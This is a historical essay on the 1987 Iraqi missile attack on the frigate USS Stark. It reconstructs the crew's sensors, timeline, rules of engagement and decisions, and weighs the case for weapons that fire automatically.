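# USS Stark in 1987 and the argument for automatic ship self-defense

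## The Persian Gulf in 1987, the ship and its defenses

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the central Persian Gulf. The Exocet is a French-made anti-ship missile that flies just above the sea at slightly under the speed of sound. Both missiles hit Stark's port side, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. Hunt and Arevalo (2022), of the Navy's history office, call the attack the deadliest on a US Navy ship since the Vietnam War. Stark's crew did not fire at the missiles or at the aircraft as it flew away.

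The ship carried several weapons meant for an attack like this. One was Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun designed to destroy missiles in roughly the last mile before impact, which can fire without waiting for a person's order. On Stark it was in standby, powered but not ready to engage. Writers on naval defense, and later on autonomous weapons, have concluded from that night that human hesitation kills and that ships must be allowed to fire automatically. How well the facts support this conclusion depends on details, and the most authoritative account of those details is the Sharp report, the formal investigation led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp and dated 12 June 1987. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released the report with nearly all of its opinions blacked out.

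### The tanker war

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the land war settled into a bloody stalemate. At sea the two countries attacked merchant ships, but their positions were unequal, as the U.S. Naval Institute explained in a survey of the fighting in 1987. Iran had destroyed Iraq's oil terminal early in the war, so Iraq exported its oil by pipeline and no tankers called there, while all of Iran's oil went out by ship. In 1981 Iraq therefore began attacking ships that served Iranian ports. Iran did not respond in kind at sea until 1984, when Iraq stepped up its attacks and extended them to the loading complex at Kharg Island. Iran then attacked ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which supported Iraq's war effort. By the end of 1986, Iraq had made 195 attacks and Iran 77, according to the most widely published American count, though other counts vary a good deal. There were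 111 attacks in 1986, up from 47 the year before.

Iraq's method made mistakes likely. Its jets flew down the Gulf with Exocets and fired at ships, and the Iraqi government then announced a hit on a "large naval target". From that wording the Naval Institute inferred that at least some pilots fired on radar data alone, from too far away to see their targets. Iran had declared a large area of the central Gulf off-limits to foreign ships, and the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Iraq considered any ship inside that zone hostile. A pilot who trusted this rule could treat a radar contact as hostile based only on its location.

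Stark was outside the zone, by 20 nautical miles according to Sharp and by 10 to 15 according to the Pentagon's account of a joint inquiry with Iraq. The Iraqi pilot was sure his target was inside it.

These flights were routine by then. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* counts 330 such missions in the nine months before the attack, with 40 ships struck. Naval Gazing's *The Tanker War Part 2* (2025), a post on a naval history blog, gives 340 sorties and 90 Exocets over ten months. Most of the ships survived because an Exocet is too small to seriously threaten a large tanker, but Stark displaced under 4,000 tons. Its sailors had seen a tanker survive a hit on an earlier deployment. In June 1984, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stark (FFG-31)*, an Iraqi missile struck an oil tank aboard the 152,000-ton tanker Alexander the Great and failed to explode. The tanker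 left under its own power, and a team from Stark went aboard to collect the fragments.

### Why American ships were there, and how they saw Iraq

American warships were in the Gulf because of oil. President Reagan (1987), in *Statement on United States Policy in the Persian Gulf*, spoke of "vital interests" in free access to the region's energy and in keeping any hostile power from dominating the region. The Navy kept a small Middle East Force at Bahrain, which Crane (2019), in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*, describes as seven ships charged with safeguarding merchant traffic. Kuwait had asked for more protection, and in early 1987 Washington agreed to put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and escort them. The first convoy sailed on 21 July, two months after the 17 May attack on Stark, so the ship was not escorting a tanker when it was attacked.

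The United States was "nominally neutral" in the war, according to *U.S. and Soviet casualties in Gulf spur drive to end Iran-Iraq war*, a press report from that month in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. In practice, the United States leaned toward Iraq. The argument for such a "tilt", as the Congressional Research Service (1987) summarized it, was that helping Iraq survive would keep a revolutionary Shi'ite government out of Baghdad. The Gulf states whose trade the Navy protected also backed Iraq. The Naval Institute's account of the attack describes Iraq as "practically an ally".

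This attitude affected how American radar plane crews labeled the Iraqi aircraft that flew over American warships every day. They used "strike support general" rather than "hostile". Naval Gazing adds that on 17 May the approaching jet appeared on the shared data network as a friendly fighter. Two days after the attack, Reagan suggested that Stark's captain had probably regarded it as "a totally friendly plane". However, Sharp recorded that in February, before Stark entered the Gulf, the Middle East Force staff told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was improbable but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

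The type of aircraft is in some doubt. Sharp identified it as a Mirage F1 fighter. According to Naval Gazing, which draws on the aviation historian Tom Cooper, it was a Falcon 50 business jet that the manufacturer had rebuilt with a Mirage cockpit on one side and a mounting for an Exocet under each wing. The difference matters little for judging the ship's defense, because everyone tracking the aircraft took it for a Mirage, and the Navy knew that an Iraqi Mirage could fire an Exocet from a nominal 38 nautical miles away.

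### The picket ship and its layers of defense

Stark was an Oliver Hazard Perry-class frigate, 445 feet long with a crew of about 215. It left Bahrain on the morning of 17 May for a position called Radar Picket Station-South. A radar picket is a ship stationed away from the rest of its force to watch the sky and report what it finds. Stark exchanged data with the destroyer Coontz, the flagship La Salle and an AWACS, an Air Force plane with a large radar on its back. The data included the position, course, speed, altitude and presumed identity of aircraft, so Stark's crew could know about a plane before their own radar detected it. That evening Coontz reported the Iraqi jet when it was 120 nautical miles from Stark, whose own radar picked it up at 70.

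An air defense system has to detect, control and engage, a scheme that *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) uses for later American ships. People and computers do most of the controlling. Stark's equipment for detecting and engaging, along with the radars that connect the two, was as follows.

| Job | Equipment | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | SPS-49 search radar | Finds aircraft at long range and gives their distance and bearing, but not their height |
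| Detect | SLQ-32 radar-warning receiver | Listens for the radars of aircraft and missiles and matches each signal to a stored library |
| Aim | Two fire-control radars | Lock on to a single target so that the missile or the gun can engage it |
| Engage | Standard missile | Shoots down aircraft at a distance of many miles |
| Engage | 76 mm gun | Fires shells at closer targets, in the air or on the water |
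| Deceive | Chaff | Clouds of reflective strips, launched from the ship, that draw radar-guided missiles away |
| Engage | Phalanx | Finds, tracks and shoots at missiles in roughly the last mile |

The Naval Institute judged that the Standard missile, the ship's main weapon, could have worked only against the aircraft, not the Exocets. Using it therefore required someone to decide to shoot at a plane. Once the Exocets were launched, the ship depended mainly on chaff and Phalanx.

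The Stark's exercise record suggested a capable ship. In exercises off Puerto Rico in 1984, its crew launched two Standard missiles at target drones and fired the Phalanx gun at simulated cruise missiles, and observers scored every engagement as a kill. But crews in an exercise know that a target is coming and don't have to work out whether it is one.

### The people between the radar and the weapons

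A warship's crew runs its sensors and weapons from one room, the combat information center. Operators there watch the radar picture and give each contact a track, a symbol with a number that follows it across the screen. Another operator watches the radar-warning receiver. They report to the officer in charge, who decides what the contact is and what to do about it. If the officer decides to shoot, a weapons control officer assigns a weapon and a technician locks a fire-control radar on to the target. The defense can fail at any of these steps, and if an early step fails, the people responsible for later steps have nothing to act on.

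The captain, Glenn Brindel, was responsible for the ship but could not spend all day in that room. A captain therefore designates tactical action officers, who may order the use of weapons when he is absent. They act within the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a force may warn, threaten or fire. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief was the tactical action officer on the evening of 17 May, and Brindel had certified him in writing. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had written authority to direct Moncrief in an emergency or to relieve him. Sharp did not spell out the tactical action officer's authority to fire, but he plainly assumed it, since he found that neither the tactical action officer, nor the executive officer, nor the weapons control officer gave an order to assign weapons or engage.

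About a third of the crew was at battle stations, which was normal for this kind of patrol. One ensign was both the weapons control officer and the watch officer for the combat information center.

### Why an Exocet appears late

The pilot of an attacking aircraft finds a ship on radar, locks on and passes the ship's position to the missile. After release, the Exocet drops close to the sea and flies toward that position on its internal navigation, using a small altimeter to hold its height. Its target-seeking radar stays off for most of the flight, then comes on near the expected position, searches for a ship and steers the missile in. A radar-warning receiver therefore has two main chances to detect the attack, first when the aircraft locks on and again when the missile's radar comes on shortly before impact.

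The ship's own radar has a different difficulty, the curve of the earth. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so anything low and far away is hidden behind the horizon. In ordinary air the greatest distance at which a radar can see a target is roughly

distance = 1.23 × (√radar height + √target height)

with the distance in nautical miles and the heights in feet. Take a radar antenna 60 feet above the water, a round figure for illustration. It can see an aircraft at 3,000 feet, the altitude that Coontz reported for the Iraqi jet, from about 77 miles away. The first Exocet hit Stark nearly 13 feet above the waterline. At that height the same radar could see a missile from only about 14 miles, which an Exocet covers in under a minute and a half.

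That is the best case, because an Exocet's body is only about 14 inches across and reflects little of the radar beam, while the waves beneath it reflect a lot. A layer of humid air also often lies just above the sea and can bend the beam, leaving gaps in coverage at distances where the missile would otherwise be detected. The aircraft, at 3,000 feet, still shows up on radar long before it launches a missile.

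### Three claims that are easy to run together

Debates over automatic weapons distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop, who watches a system that engages by itself and can stop it. Phalanx allows either arrangement, depending on its mode. If the operator fails to act because they are absent, distracted or unsure, a system that needs approval won't fire, but one that doesn't need it can fire at whatever it has picked out.

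People who cite Stark often merge three claims that each need their own evidence: that the ship should have acted sooner, that people decide too slowly for this kind of attack, and that weapons should therefore be set to fire automatically.

The first complaint was that the crew should have acted sooner. Within days, according to another May 1987 report in Papers Past, military experts were baffled that a ship which had detected the jet's targeting radar had not prepared for a possible attack. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the watch knew that night and when, what their orders allowed, and which weapons they had ready.

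The claim that people are too slow to defend a ship applies well beyond Stark. It rests on how quickly a missile covers the distance from the horizon, compared with how long trained people need to recognize a threat and order fire. The time available depends on whether it is counted from the detection of the aircraft or from the appearance of the missile. The aircraft was on Stark's radar for about eleven minutes before the ship was hit, and the missiles were above its horizon for perhaps a tenth of that. In a third report from that month in Papers Past, a critic of the Defense Department said the key problems for American ships in the Gulf were identifying hostile planes in time to attack them and deflecting sea-skimming missiles. These are separate problems, and a crew has far less time for the second.

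The attack on the Stark is not enough evidence on its own for a policy of letting weapons fire automatically. A navy would also have to know how reliably such weapons stop real missiles, what else they would shoot at, and how often friendly or neutral aircraft come within their range. Even if people are too slow to respond in the last minute of a missile's flight, a navy could still prefer another remedy, such as challenging aircraft earlier or launching chaff on suspicion, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

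## The attack minute by minute, and what the sensors showed

Investigators could time the events of that evening only to about a minute. Rear Admiral Sharp's team pieced them together from testimony, the ship's logs and radio traffic that another frigate had recorded, and the clocks did not agree. The version of the Sharp report that the U.S. Navy released puts the first missile hit at about 2109 local time. *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned* (Darwin, 1988), a paper from the Navy's ship engineering command, puts it at about 2112. The Pentagon's summary of its joint inquiry with Iraq uses a clock an hour ahead of both.

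The intervals between events matter more than the clock times, and for the missiles, at least, the reported intervals are consistent. According to the Pentagon's summary, as reported by the Los Angeles Times, the pilot fired his two Exocets 70 seconds apart and they hit 25 seconds apart. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the first launch 22.5 nautical miles from the ship. Middaugh and Pitrof (2025), in *Case Studies in Damage Control*, a volume from the Navy's history office, put the second at 15 nautical miles. An Exocet covers about 10 nautical miles a minute, so the second missile, with 7.5 fewer miles to fly, needed about 45 seconds less. That difference accounts for the shorter gap between impacts.

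The table follows Sharp's times, with some distances from the Naval Institute and from Middaugh and Pitrof.

| Time | Distance of jet (nautical miles) | What happened | Who had the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | about 200 | Crew of a radar plane report an Iraqi aircraft heading south | Stark's watch, and the captain by 2005 |
| 2015 | | Captain tells the tactical action officer to watch it | Both men |
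| 2050 | | Phalanx operator leaves his post | The senior technician, but no officer |
| 2058 | 70 | Jet appears on Stark's own radar | The watch, but not the captain |
| 2102 | | Petty officer predicts a pass at four miles; jet's radar locks on to the ship | The tactical action officer |
| 2103 | 43 | Petty officer asks to warn the jet; the answer is "No, wait" | The tactical action officer |
| 2105 | 32.5 | Jet turns toward the ship | Nobody aboard |
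| 2107 | 22.5 | Pilot fires the first missile; lookout reports a light | The bridge, which takes it for a surface contact |
| 2108 | 15 | Pilot fires the second missile; Stark sends two radio warnings | Nobody aboard recognizes the launch |
| 2109 | about 10 | Lookout calls "missile inbound"; both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | The bridge and a phone talker, but not the tactical action officer |

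### An hour's notice

Stark's watch knew about the jet for more than an hour before the jet attacked. At about 2000 the crew of an Air Force AWACS radar plane reported it, and its position reached Stark over the data link as track number 2202. Ten minutes later Stark's watch asked the AWACS crew to confirm that 2202 was an Iraqi military aircraft. Captain Brindel stopped in the combat information center at 2015 and told Lieutenant Moncrief, the tactical action officer, to watch the jet closely. He added that recent Iraqi flights had been going farther south.

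The crews tracking the jet described it differently. The AWACS crew labeled it "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi". Coontz's crew said repeatedly, on a radio circuit that Stark's watch could hear, that 2202 was flying a ship attack profile, the Navy's term for the path Iraqi pilots took when hunting ships. When the jet finally appeared on Stark's own radar, a petty officer marked it "air unknown". None of these descriptions was exactly wrong, but only someone listening to the radio would have heard the alarming one.

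Stark began a full-power engine trial at 2024, and Brindel, busy with the trial, was on the bridge from 2031. By about 2045 he knew that the jet was 120 miles to the northwest and on an attack profile. At 2055 he asked why Coontz was reporting an aircraft that his own radar operators did not have on their screens. In the combat information center, a petty officer reached over a colleague's shoulder and switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile setting. By 2058 the jet had appeared, 70 miles out. The engine trial had by then ended early and was not entirely successful, and Brindel had just left the bridge for his cabin. Sharp found that nobody told Brindel the ship had radar contact.

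### From radar contact to the turn

Two of the most important posts, the Phalanx gun and one of the weapons consoles, were empty during the next few minutes because the technician who ran both had gone to the toilet at 2050. The senior technician had given him permission, but neither man told Moncrief or the ensign supervising the room. At 2104 the senior technician sent a sailor to find him, but he had not returned by the time the ship was under attack.

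The weapons control officer's console was empty too. Captain Brindel believed the ship was at Condition III Yellow, but Moncrief and the ensign who doubled as watch officer thought it was at Condition III White, a lower level of readiness. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that this was why the ensign had not set up his console for the higher level.

At about 2100 the operator who tracked surface contacts reported one almost dead ahead. By 2104 he had it about 10 miles away and due to pass within 1,000 yards. The watch checked it with a second radar and eventually decided that nothing was there. It is impossible to say how much attention this took from the jet, but a watch has to deal with a possible near-collision, and this one came at a bad time.

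At 2102 a petty officer who was following the jet closely told Moncrief that it would pass within four miles of the ship. According to Sharp, the watch had assumed 11 miles when the jet first began to close. Such predictions are based on an aircraft's present course and speed, so they hold only if the pilot flies straight on. But Iraqi pilots on these missions usually flew south, parallel to the Kuwaiti and Saudi coasts, to a point north of Bahrain and then turned left toward Iran, according to Tom Cooper in *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate and Killed 37 Sailors*. The four-mile figure was also no reason for comfort, because the pilot could fire from 38 miles away.

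Also at 2102, according to the Naval Institute, the jet's radar locked on to Stark for several seconds, and Moncrief was told. A lock means that the pilot has singled out one target instead of searching everything in front of the jet. In the Pentagon's account of the same signals, the crew noticed the jet's radar only when the jet was 27 miles away, and judged that the radar was searching. The Navy has blacked out several of Sharp's findings for these minutes, so his report does not show which account is right.

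At 2103 the petty officer asked Moncrief for permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief said, "No, wait". The jet was 43 miles away and closing at about five miles a minute, so it was roughly a minute from the nominal range of its missile. Moncrief had put off requesting the jet's identity, which was the first step under the rules of engagement for a case like this. The watch expected the encounter to end quietly, and since 2101 the petty officer had been getting ready to record data for the report that ships had to file after warning an aircraft.

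Lieutenant Commander Raymond Gajan, the executive officer, came in at about 2104 on an administrative errand. The officer he wanted was busy, so he waited near the chart table. He could have overruled Moncrief, but he did not ask what was going on. At around the same time, the Middle East Force staff radioed to ask whether Stark was following track 2202. The watch replied that they held it on radar and judged it to be an Iraqi F1.

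### The last four minutes

At 2105 the jet turned east, toward the ship. From then on its bearing from Stark stayed nearly constant while its range decreased, as happens with anything on a collision course. The radar operator's track showed this, but nobody in the room noticed. Moncrief saw the turn at about 2107, the same minute the pilot fired his first missile.

Moncrief then gave several orders in quick succession, but there were delays in carrying out most of them. He told the ensign to call the captain, but Brindel didn't answer in his cabin and wasn't on the bridge. Moncrief told the ensign to take the weapons control console. Gajan was sitting at it, so the ensign had to ask him to move before starting to set it up. An electronic warfare operator got permission to go outside and arm the chaff launchers, which took about 45 seconds. The Phalanx stayed in standby.

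The ship sent its first radio warning at 2108, when the jet was about 12 miles away by the petty officer's estimate. The warning was addressed to "unknown aircraft" and gave the pilot the ship's direction and distance. The prescribed wording also included the aircraft's course, speed and altitude, so that a pilot could tell the message was for him. A second warning followed 37 seconds later. The first missile was already in the air, so neither warning could have stopped it. Iraqi officers later told American investigators that the pilot had been monitoring the international radio channels and had heard nothing.

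At 2107 the forward lookout reported a bright light on the horizon off the port bow. It was the first missile launch, but he or the bridge took it for a surface contact. About two minutes later, when the missile was nearly there, he called "missile inbound" twice over the ship's internal phone line. The call reached the bridge, where a junior officer could see the missile himself. It also reached a sailor wearing a headset in the combat information center, but it did not get from him to Moncrief, who was in the same room. An Exocet fired from 22.5 miles takes about two and a quarter minutes to arrive, so if the light had been correctly identified as a launch, Moncrief would have had most of that time to respond.

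At about 2109 a technician locked a fire-control radar on to the jet. An officer started to tell the Middle East Force that Stark had been "locked-on to twice", but broke off. Then the first missile hit. Someone on the bridge sounded general quarters, the alarm that sends the whole crew to battle stations, and announced a second missile on the port side. Brindel left his cabin and reached the combat information center as the second missile struck. Below decks, Lieutenant Art Conklin, who organized damage control, heard grinding metal and thought that Stark had collided with another ship. MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark* (2026) reprints his recollection.

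Moncrief's answer at 2103 can fairly be called hesitation, but the word poorly describes most of what went wrong afterward. For two minutes nobody noticed the turn. Once Moncrief noticed it, he acted, but a console was empty, a technician was absent and he couldn't find the captain. The clearest warning reached a phone talker and was not passed on. These failures call for different remedies, and a faster decision by the tactical action officer would have fixed only some of them.

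### What the instruments picked up

The air-search radar worked, and an operator tracked the jet on it continuously from 2101 until the first missile hit. He did so by hand because the ship's automatic tracker, which is meant to pick targets out of the radar returns and follow them without an operator's help, was broken. Nobody had filed the report that would have informed the Navy of the fault. A working tracker might have made the jet's turn at 2105 easier to spot, but it is hard to blame the broken one for much, since the information was available without it.

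It is less clear whether the radar picked up the missiles themselves. Cooper says it did not. The Naval Institute thought an operator should have been able to see the first Exocet separate from the jet, but it pointed to the missile's small size and left the question open. On 14 May, three days before the attack, the Navy had tested one of Stark's sister ships and a cruiser against simulated Exocets off Puerto Rico. The defenses rated only "adequate" against the latest version of the missile, and at times the ships lost track of it.

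The radar-warning receiver should have been the better instrument for detecting an incoming Exocet, since the missile switches on its own radar before it hits. The receiver had an audible alarm for incoming missiles, but the main operator had turned it off. He said afterward that it sounded too easily and distracted him from analyzing other signals. With the alarm off, the receiver could warn of a missile only by showing a symbol on his screen, and neither of the two operators reported seeing one.

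Accounts disagree about why this happened. Middaugh and Pitrof write that the equipment detected the missiles but the crew mistook their signals for the jet's fire-control radar. If so, the seven-to-ten-second lock-on that an operator heard at about 2108 may have come from an Exocet. The Naval Institute attributes that signal to the jet. It adds that the receiver's library of known signals may have been flawed or out of date, that the pilot may have tried to jam the receiver, and that the operator may have looked away to answer Moncrief. Specialists told the Institute that the symbol for an incoming missile is extremely difficult to mistake for anything else, which makes a simple misreading less likely but doesn't help decide among the other explanations.

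The Institute suggested that all this may be irrelevant, because Moncrief already knew that an Iraqi jet had locked on to his ship and was getting close. That seems right for the decision to challenge the jet or prepare weapons against it. It is less convincing for the last minute, when the ship had only chaff or a close-range gun left and the crew needed to know that missiles were in the air and where they were coming from. Nobody in the combat information center who could order the use of either defense knew this.

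### Fire and rescue

Both missiles hit the port side near the bow, in the crew's sleeping quarters. The first warhead failed to explode, but the missile broke up, and pieces of it crossed the ship diagonally, scattering burning propellant and stopping about 80 feet from the entry hole. The second warhead exploded a few feet inside the hull, and much of its blast went back out through the side. Each missile brought in roughly 300 pounds of unspent propellant, which burns at 3,000 to 3,500 degrees Fahrenheit and contains its own oxidizer. Sharp concluded that the first missile had done more damage than the second, because it carried its propellant deeper into the ship.

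The first missile appears to have caused some of the deaths, although the Naval Institute attributed the casualties to the second. Three of the dead, in the chief petty officers' quarters, appeared to have been killed by heat or flame from the first missile, and most of the others were in the compartment that both missiles hit. Stopping one of the two would still have left Stark with a very serious fire. According to Darwin, heat passed up through an unbroken steel deck, ignited an equipment room within an hour or two, and later ignited the combat information center above, which the watch had already abandoned.

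The crew saved the ship over the following day. The first missile had broken the pipe that carried firefighting water. When engineers sealed off the break at 2138, they restored pressure toward the stern but left the bow without water, including the magazine that held the ship's own missiles. Sailors ran hoses over the top of the superstructure to cool the magazine, and a salvage tug, Smit Rangoon, came alongside during the night and turned its water cannon on the same area. So much water collected inside that Stark leaned 16 degrees to port, and Gajan ordered men to cut holes in the bulkheads above the main deck to drain it. Sailors in the after part of the ship ran out of oxygen canisters at 0114, although Stark had sailed with about three times its allowance. Other ships brought more canisters and fresh firefighters, and the fires were out by the evening of 18 May. Nobody died or was seriously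 injured in the effort. The crew was unusually well prepared. A second article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that no sailor on Stark could be promoted without proving his skill at damage control. The Institute's first account says the crew had help, and Middaugh and Pitrof doubt that the exhausted sailors could have managed without the teams from the destroyers Waddell and Conyngham.

### Where the ship was

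Iraq maintained that Stark had been inside the Iranian-declared zone, 20 to 25 miles east of where the Americans placed it. The evidence for the American account is much stronger. Sharp estimated the ship's location by starting from a satellite navigation fix at 2100, nine minutes before the first hit, and projecting forward along its course using the speeds in the engine log. The Pentagon's tracking data from the AWACS, Coontz and Stark also put the ship outside the zone.

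Iraq's version depended on a pilot whom American investigators never got to question. He fired on radar alone, in the dark, and would have worked out the ship's position from his own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, the two governments disagreed about where both the jet and the ship were. A navigation error by the pilot would produce both disagreements, because it would shift both positions on his map together. That is a guess, but it requires only one mistake, whereas Iraq's version requires the satellite fix and three sets of tracking data to be wrong.

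### What the pilot was flying

The aircraft's identity is harder to settle. It was dark, and the jet was still about 10 miles away when the technician locked on to it, so the Americans identified it from its radar signal and from what Iraq told them. The signal was that of a Cyrano IV, the radar of the Mirage F1 that Sharp named. But his team was unsure whether a Mirage F1 could carry two Exocets, and this was one of the technical questions on which it sought outside help. The Pentagon's account of the joint inquiry described the jet as modified to carry two.

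Cooper proposes instead that the rebuilt Falcon 50 made the attack, which would explain both the second missile and the Mirage signal. He writes that the only Exocet-armed Mirage Iraq had in May 1987 could carry one missile, and that the first model able to carry two arrived later that year. The Falcon, delivered in February, had the Mirage's radar and weapons system and could carry two. The National Interest's *How a Modified Iraqi Falcon 50 Business Jet Nearly Destroyed a US Frigate* (2019), which summarizes a book by Cooper and Milos Sipos, adds that the pilot handed over to a co-pilot at the Mirage controls for the attack.

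Cooper's account relies mainly on an unnamed Iraqi pilot, and it gets parts of the American side wrong. For instance, he says Brindel ordered the radio warning, but Brindel was in his cabin at the time. MiGFlug, a commercial aviation blog, cites footage of such an aircraft on Iraqi state television in 1989, but this would show only that the aircraft existed. *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy Was Fired by an Iraqi Business Plane*, a popular article on Military.com, claims that the Navy's own inquiry ruled out a Mirage, but Sharp found the opposite.

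Middaugh and Pitrof's volume for the Navy's history office is a stronger source. It identifies the aircraft as a modified Falcon 50, citing a 2014 history of the war by Williamson Murray and Kevin Woods. The Navy has not been consistent, since a commemoration from its press office still names a Mirage. The jet's speed doesn't show which it was, because either aircraft could have closed on Stark at 300 to 400 knots. The Falcon 50 is more likely, mainly because it accounts for the second missile without requiring a special Mirage that nobody has since identified.

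## Why the watch officer waited

Most of the evidence suggests that Lieutenant Moncrief did not think the Iraqi jet would attack. "Hesitated" is therefore probably the wrong word for what he did, since it implies that he saw a threat and could not bring himself to act on it. When he answered "No, wait" at 2103, he was putting off a radio message, not a shot. He had reasons for thinking the jet would not attack, some of them good, but his orders allowed him to do much more than he did.

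### What the rules allowed

The rules of engagement in force that night came from a standing operation order of the Middle East Force and a message of August 1986. In the parts Sharp quoted, a commander had "not only the right, but also the responsibility" to take all possible measures to protect his unit. He could act against "the imminent threat of attack" as well as an attack itself. The plainest line was "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

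The rules set out a series of steps short of force. The crew first had to ask a potentially hostile or unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, and keep asking until they got a satisfactory answer or the time came for a warning. They had to warn a pilot who stayed silent and kept coming, one who left his intentions unclear, or one who claimed to be harmless and then maneuvered threateningly. Using the prescribed wording, they told him that he was heading into danger and might face "United States defensive measures". If he ignored the radio, they had to "do something to attract attention".

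The Navy has blacked out the list of further steps, but the U.S. Naval Institute pointed to an obvious one, locking a fire-control radar on to the jet, which the pilot could not have ignored. According to the ship's reports, Stark's crew had not done this to any aircraft since joining the force.

A crew has to start these steps early. Stark's crew sent its two radio messages little more than half a minute apart. At that pace, a request, a warning and one further signal, each followed by a pause for an answer, would take nearly two minutes, and in that time the jet covered about nine miles. To finish before the jet came within 38 miles, the nominal range of its missile, the crew needed to send the first request shortly after 2102, when the jet was about 47 miles away. The petty officer asked permission at 2103, which was, if anything, a little late.

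Three days before the attack, another ship in the same force took precautions that the rules permitted. The Naval Institute reported that an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz, and the crew radioed the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for a reply, they turned the ship broadside so its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward them, and nobody had to decide whether to shoot him down. The precautions would have done little harm if he had not been a threat.

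Sharp thought the rules were sufficient for the crew to defend the ship "without absorbing the first hit". The Navy later blacked out this opinion, among others, but the Naval Institute had by then printed it from the unclassified version. The Navy Regulations of 1973 had already recognized a right to fire first against an immediate threat, according to a 1989 article on rules of engagement from the U.S. Naval Institute.

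### What the Navy had told the ship

On 28 February, in Djibouti, the Middle East Force staff briefed members of the Stark's crew before the ship entered the Gulf. An intelligence officer explained how to recognize the flight path of an Iraqi jet hunting for ships. Another officer covered the rules of engagement. According to Sharp's summary, the second officer thought a deliberate attack on American ships was unlikely but called an indiscriminate attack "a significant danger".

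In an indiscriminate attack, the pilot fires without establishing whose ship he is firing at, so good relations with Iraq were no protection. Telling the pilot whom he was approaching might help, and the same officer said that ships were obligated to give unknown aircraft their identity and position for this reason. If Moncrief asked himself only whether Iraq would want to attack an American frigate, he had reason to feel reassured. But only a radio call could have settled whether this pilot knew he was approaching one.

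The warnings grew more specific in the last week. On 14 May the staff told its ships that the Iraqis had flown an attack profile in the central Gulf, and that it expected more such flights over the next two weeks. An advisory on 16 May described missions on 13 and 14 May that had gone south of latitude 27°30′ north, and warned again of a possible indiscriminate attack. The next evening Stark was 43 nautical miles south of that line. On 16 May Captain Brindel attended a briefing on these flights, and Iraqi jets flew two more missions on the morning of the 17th.

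Navy officials nevertheless told Senate staff that Stark had no reason to expect an attack because it was at least 40 miles south of the main war zone, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *War in the Persian Gulf* (1987). That is hard to reconcile with the intelligence the Navy had been sending the ship. In his essay *There Are No Benign Operations*, Miller (2017), a serving naval officer, blames the crew, who he says discounted that intelligence. It is less clear how much of it Moncrief had read, but he had heard the gist from Brindel, who reminded him at 2015 that Iraqi flights had been going farther south.

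### Why the jet looked harmless

Past experience gave the watch some reason to discount these warnings. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 missions in nine months without hitting an American warship. Defense Secretary Weinberger (1987) wrote in *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf* that before Stark, nobody had attacked an American-flagged ship in the Gulf, or any other vessel close to an American warship. Senate staff also heard that two days before the attack, a jet had made an almost identical run at an American frigate in about the same place, then flown on after the crew radioed warnings. This may be a garbled version of the Coontz encounter, but either encounter would have encouraged a watch officer to expect the same outcome.

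The risk that any single flight would attack an American warship was probably below 1 percent. At 1 percent, a run of 330 missions without an attack would have occurred only about 4 percent of the time. But most of those flights may never have come near an American ship, so the record is less reassuring than it looks. A risk that small is a strong argument against shooting down an aircraft on suspicion, but hardly one against making a radio call or arming the chaff launchers on a ship with more than 200 people aboard.

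The watch did not make this distinction. They assumed that the aircraft "would fly benignly by", in Sharp's words. Moncrief gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an indiscriminate attack, though he and the others knew what the jet could carry. The petty officer preparing to file the usual report on a warned aircraft presumably expected to send a warning, but as a matter of routine.

The petty officer preparing the report followed the jet more closely than anyone else and asked to warn it. Miller counts this paperwork as a distraction, and it may still have distracted the room as a whole.

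Politics may have played a part too. A Naval Institute article said that before 17 May the force's commanders worried above all about mines and "political incidents". Shooting down an aircraft from a country that was nearly an ally would have been a serious one. The article suggests that the February briefing encouraged general restraint, observing that "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." It also suggests that Stark's crew, new to the Gulf, picked up the veterans' confidence that the radar planes and data links had everything in the air under control.

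This plausibly explains why nobody in the room was thinking about missiles, but it explains less well why the watch officer waited to radio the pilot. Asking a pilot to identify himself carries almost no political risk, and the force's staff had told ships to do it.

### Two ideas of the ship's readiness

Weinberger described the Navy's five conditions of readiness to Congress, from Condition I, general quarters, to Condition V, in port with no weapons manned. In Condition III, the usual state on patrol in the Gulf, those on watch had to be able to "conduct or repel an urgent attack" while everyone else ran to battle stations.

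Everyone agreed that Stark was in Condition III, but the captain thought it was Condition III Yellow and the watch thought it was Condition III White. Sharp's published findings do not define the colors. According to the Naval Institute's 1989 article, yellow indicated probable hostile intent in the Navy's warnings to fighter crews. If the ship's colors had similar meanings, the captain thought his watch was prepared for trouble, while the watch thought it was on an ordinary patrol.

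That would make sense of the exchange at 2015, when Brindel told Moncrief to keep a close eye on the jet and then left. If Brindel thought the weapons consoles were manned and set up, he might reasonably have felt that he needed to ask for nothing more. Moncrief would have heard only an instruction to watch if he thought the ship was at White. This is an inference, but it would explain why both men knew about the jet and did so little about it.

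The confusion may have been partly due to timing. According to Miller, Stark had just spent eight days in Bahrain for maintenance, and this was its first evening back at sea. That is only a partial excuse, though. The Naval Institute held that Condition III by itself required people at every weapon and sensor station, whatever the color.

### Failure to recognize, delay, or lack of authority

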